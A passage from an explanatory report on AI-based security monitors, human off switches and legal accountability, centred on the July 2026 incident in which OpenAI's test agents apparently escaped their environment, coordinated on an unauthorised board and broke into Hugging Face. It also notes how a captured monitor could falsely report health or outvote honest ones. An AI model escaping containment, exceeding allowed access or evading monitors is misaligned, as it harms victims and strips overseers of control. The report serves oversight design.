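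In the prototype, nothing monitors the Sentinels. If one crashes, the agents it watches can lose their protection without anyone noticing. Gosmar and Dahl suggest that Sentinels should regularly report their own state. That would reveal a crash, but a captured Sentinel could keep reporting that all was well.

Gijsen and colleagues at TNO prefer local responses that a person can overrule. They write that, in their experience, people trust such a system only if a supervisor can immediately switch it to monitoring and logging. The supervisor must also be able to undo changes the system has made to itself and restore an approved configuration. The researchers would mostly keep AI out of the basic layer that restarts applications, and use it in a higher layer whose changes a supervisor can reverse. They did not test these controls in their experiments.

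*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* adds that the power to stop an agent must lie outside the part of the system that learns. If the agent had learned to obey the stop command, further training could weaken that obedience.

| Design | Central approval for each response | Central view | Central authority over rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's Falcon | No | Partly, through the vendor's cloud | Yes |
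| TNO's Lymphocyte | No | Shared tools within each cluster | Yes |
| Sentinel Agents | Usually, from the Coordinator | Yes | Yes |
| ALIGN's plan for 2035 | Rarely | Yes | Global layer, with standards that emerge among AIs |
| Morris | No | Not stated | Not stated |

An off switch that reaches every detector is a single point of failure too, because an attacker who captured it could disable the whole defence. A company could give each site its own switch and require two people to use it. The switch could also be limited to TNO's first function, which stops automatic responses but keeps the logs. An attacker who captured one switch could then stop the automatic responses at that site, but could not use it to wipe machines or hide what happened next.

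### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each company had evidence that the other lacked.

Hugging Face could work out what the intruders had done on its own systems. In its report of 27 July, it counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents reached internal infrastructure, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) includes the finding that these datasets seemed to contain challenges and solutions from tests of hacking ability.

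Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company had detected and investigated unexpected behaviour by its models. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that after this investigation OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they were no longer valid, because Hugging Face had already responded to the attack. Hugging Face did not need to know who the intruders were to shut them out, which is good evidence for local response. But the two companies had to be in contact to connect the attack with its source.

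Other facts could be found only by using records from many agents. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. A detector on one agent might have flagged a strange message, but it could not have counted the participants. OpenAI also identified other organisations whose exposed credentials the agents had used in the attack. Those organisations would have had little chance of discovering the connection from their own records.

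But a wide view did not prevent the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind it had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI ran those environments, so it was best placed to find the evidence. Central records help only if somebody examines them and has the authority to stop the work.

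The outside review was also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warning signs of the previous weeks, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of what it missed.

The incident also weakens ALIGN's argument from numbers. About 58% of the agents joined the attack, but standard voting protocols work only if fewer than a third of the nodes are hostile. If a network of monitors behaved like these agents, the attackers would control the vote. The comparison is rough, because these agents were taking a hacking test and nobody had asked them to monitor each other. But only two models were involved in the intrusion, and a network of monitors could easily have as little variety. One lesson OpenAI drew is that controls for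 preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be independent of one another.

### Who answers for the response

Legal duties also depend on someone being in charge. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it, reverse its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Under Article 73, the maker must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the most serious cases, and must investigate the cause.

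Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and have had to since August 2025.

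A detector will often not count as high-risk itself, because the Act's preamble says that components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure. But the system it guards may be high-risk, and then the people who oversee that system need to know when a detector has interfered with it and how to undo the interference. A detector that restarts a machine and erases the traces, as TNO's can, also makes incidents harder to investigate. A company can let its detectors act without approval and still meet these duties if it keeps the records and gives a named person a working off switch.

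In the United States, Schneier asks why OpenAI has not faced charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Schneier compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. A court convicted Robert Morris, the student who wrote the worm, under the same law. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, prosecutors at least know which company to investigate. By contrast, if a worldwide network of AI monitors shut down a hospital's computers under a standard that no person had set, the hospital might not know whom to ask to restore them, and the authorities might not know who should send them a report.
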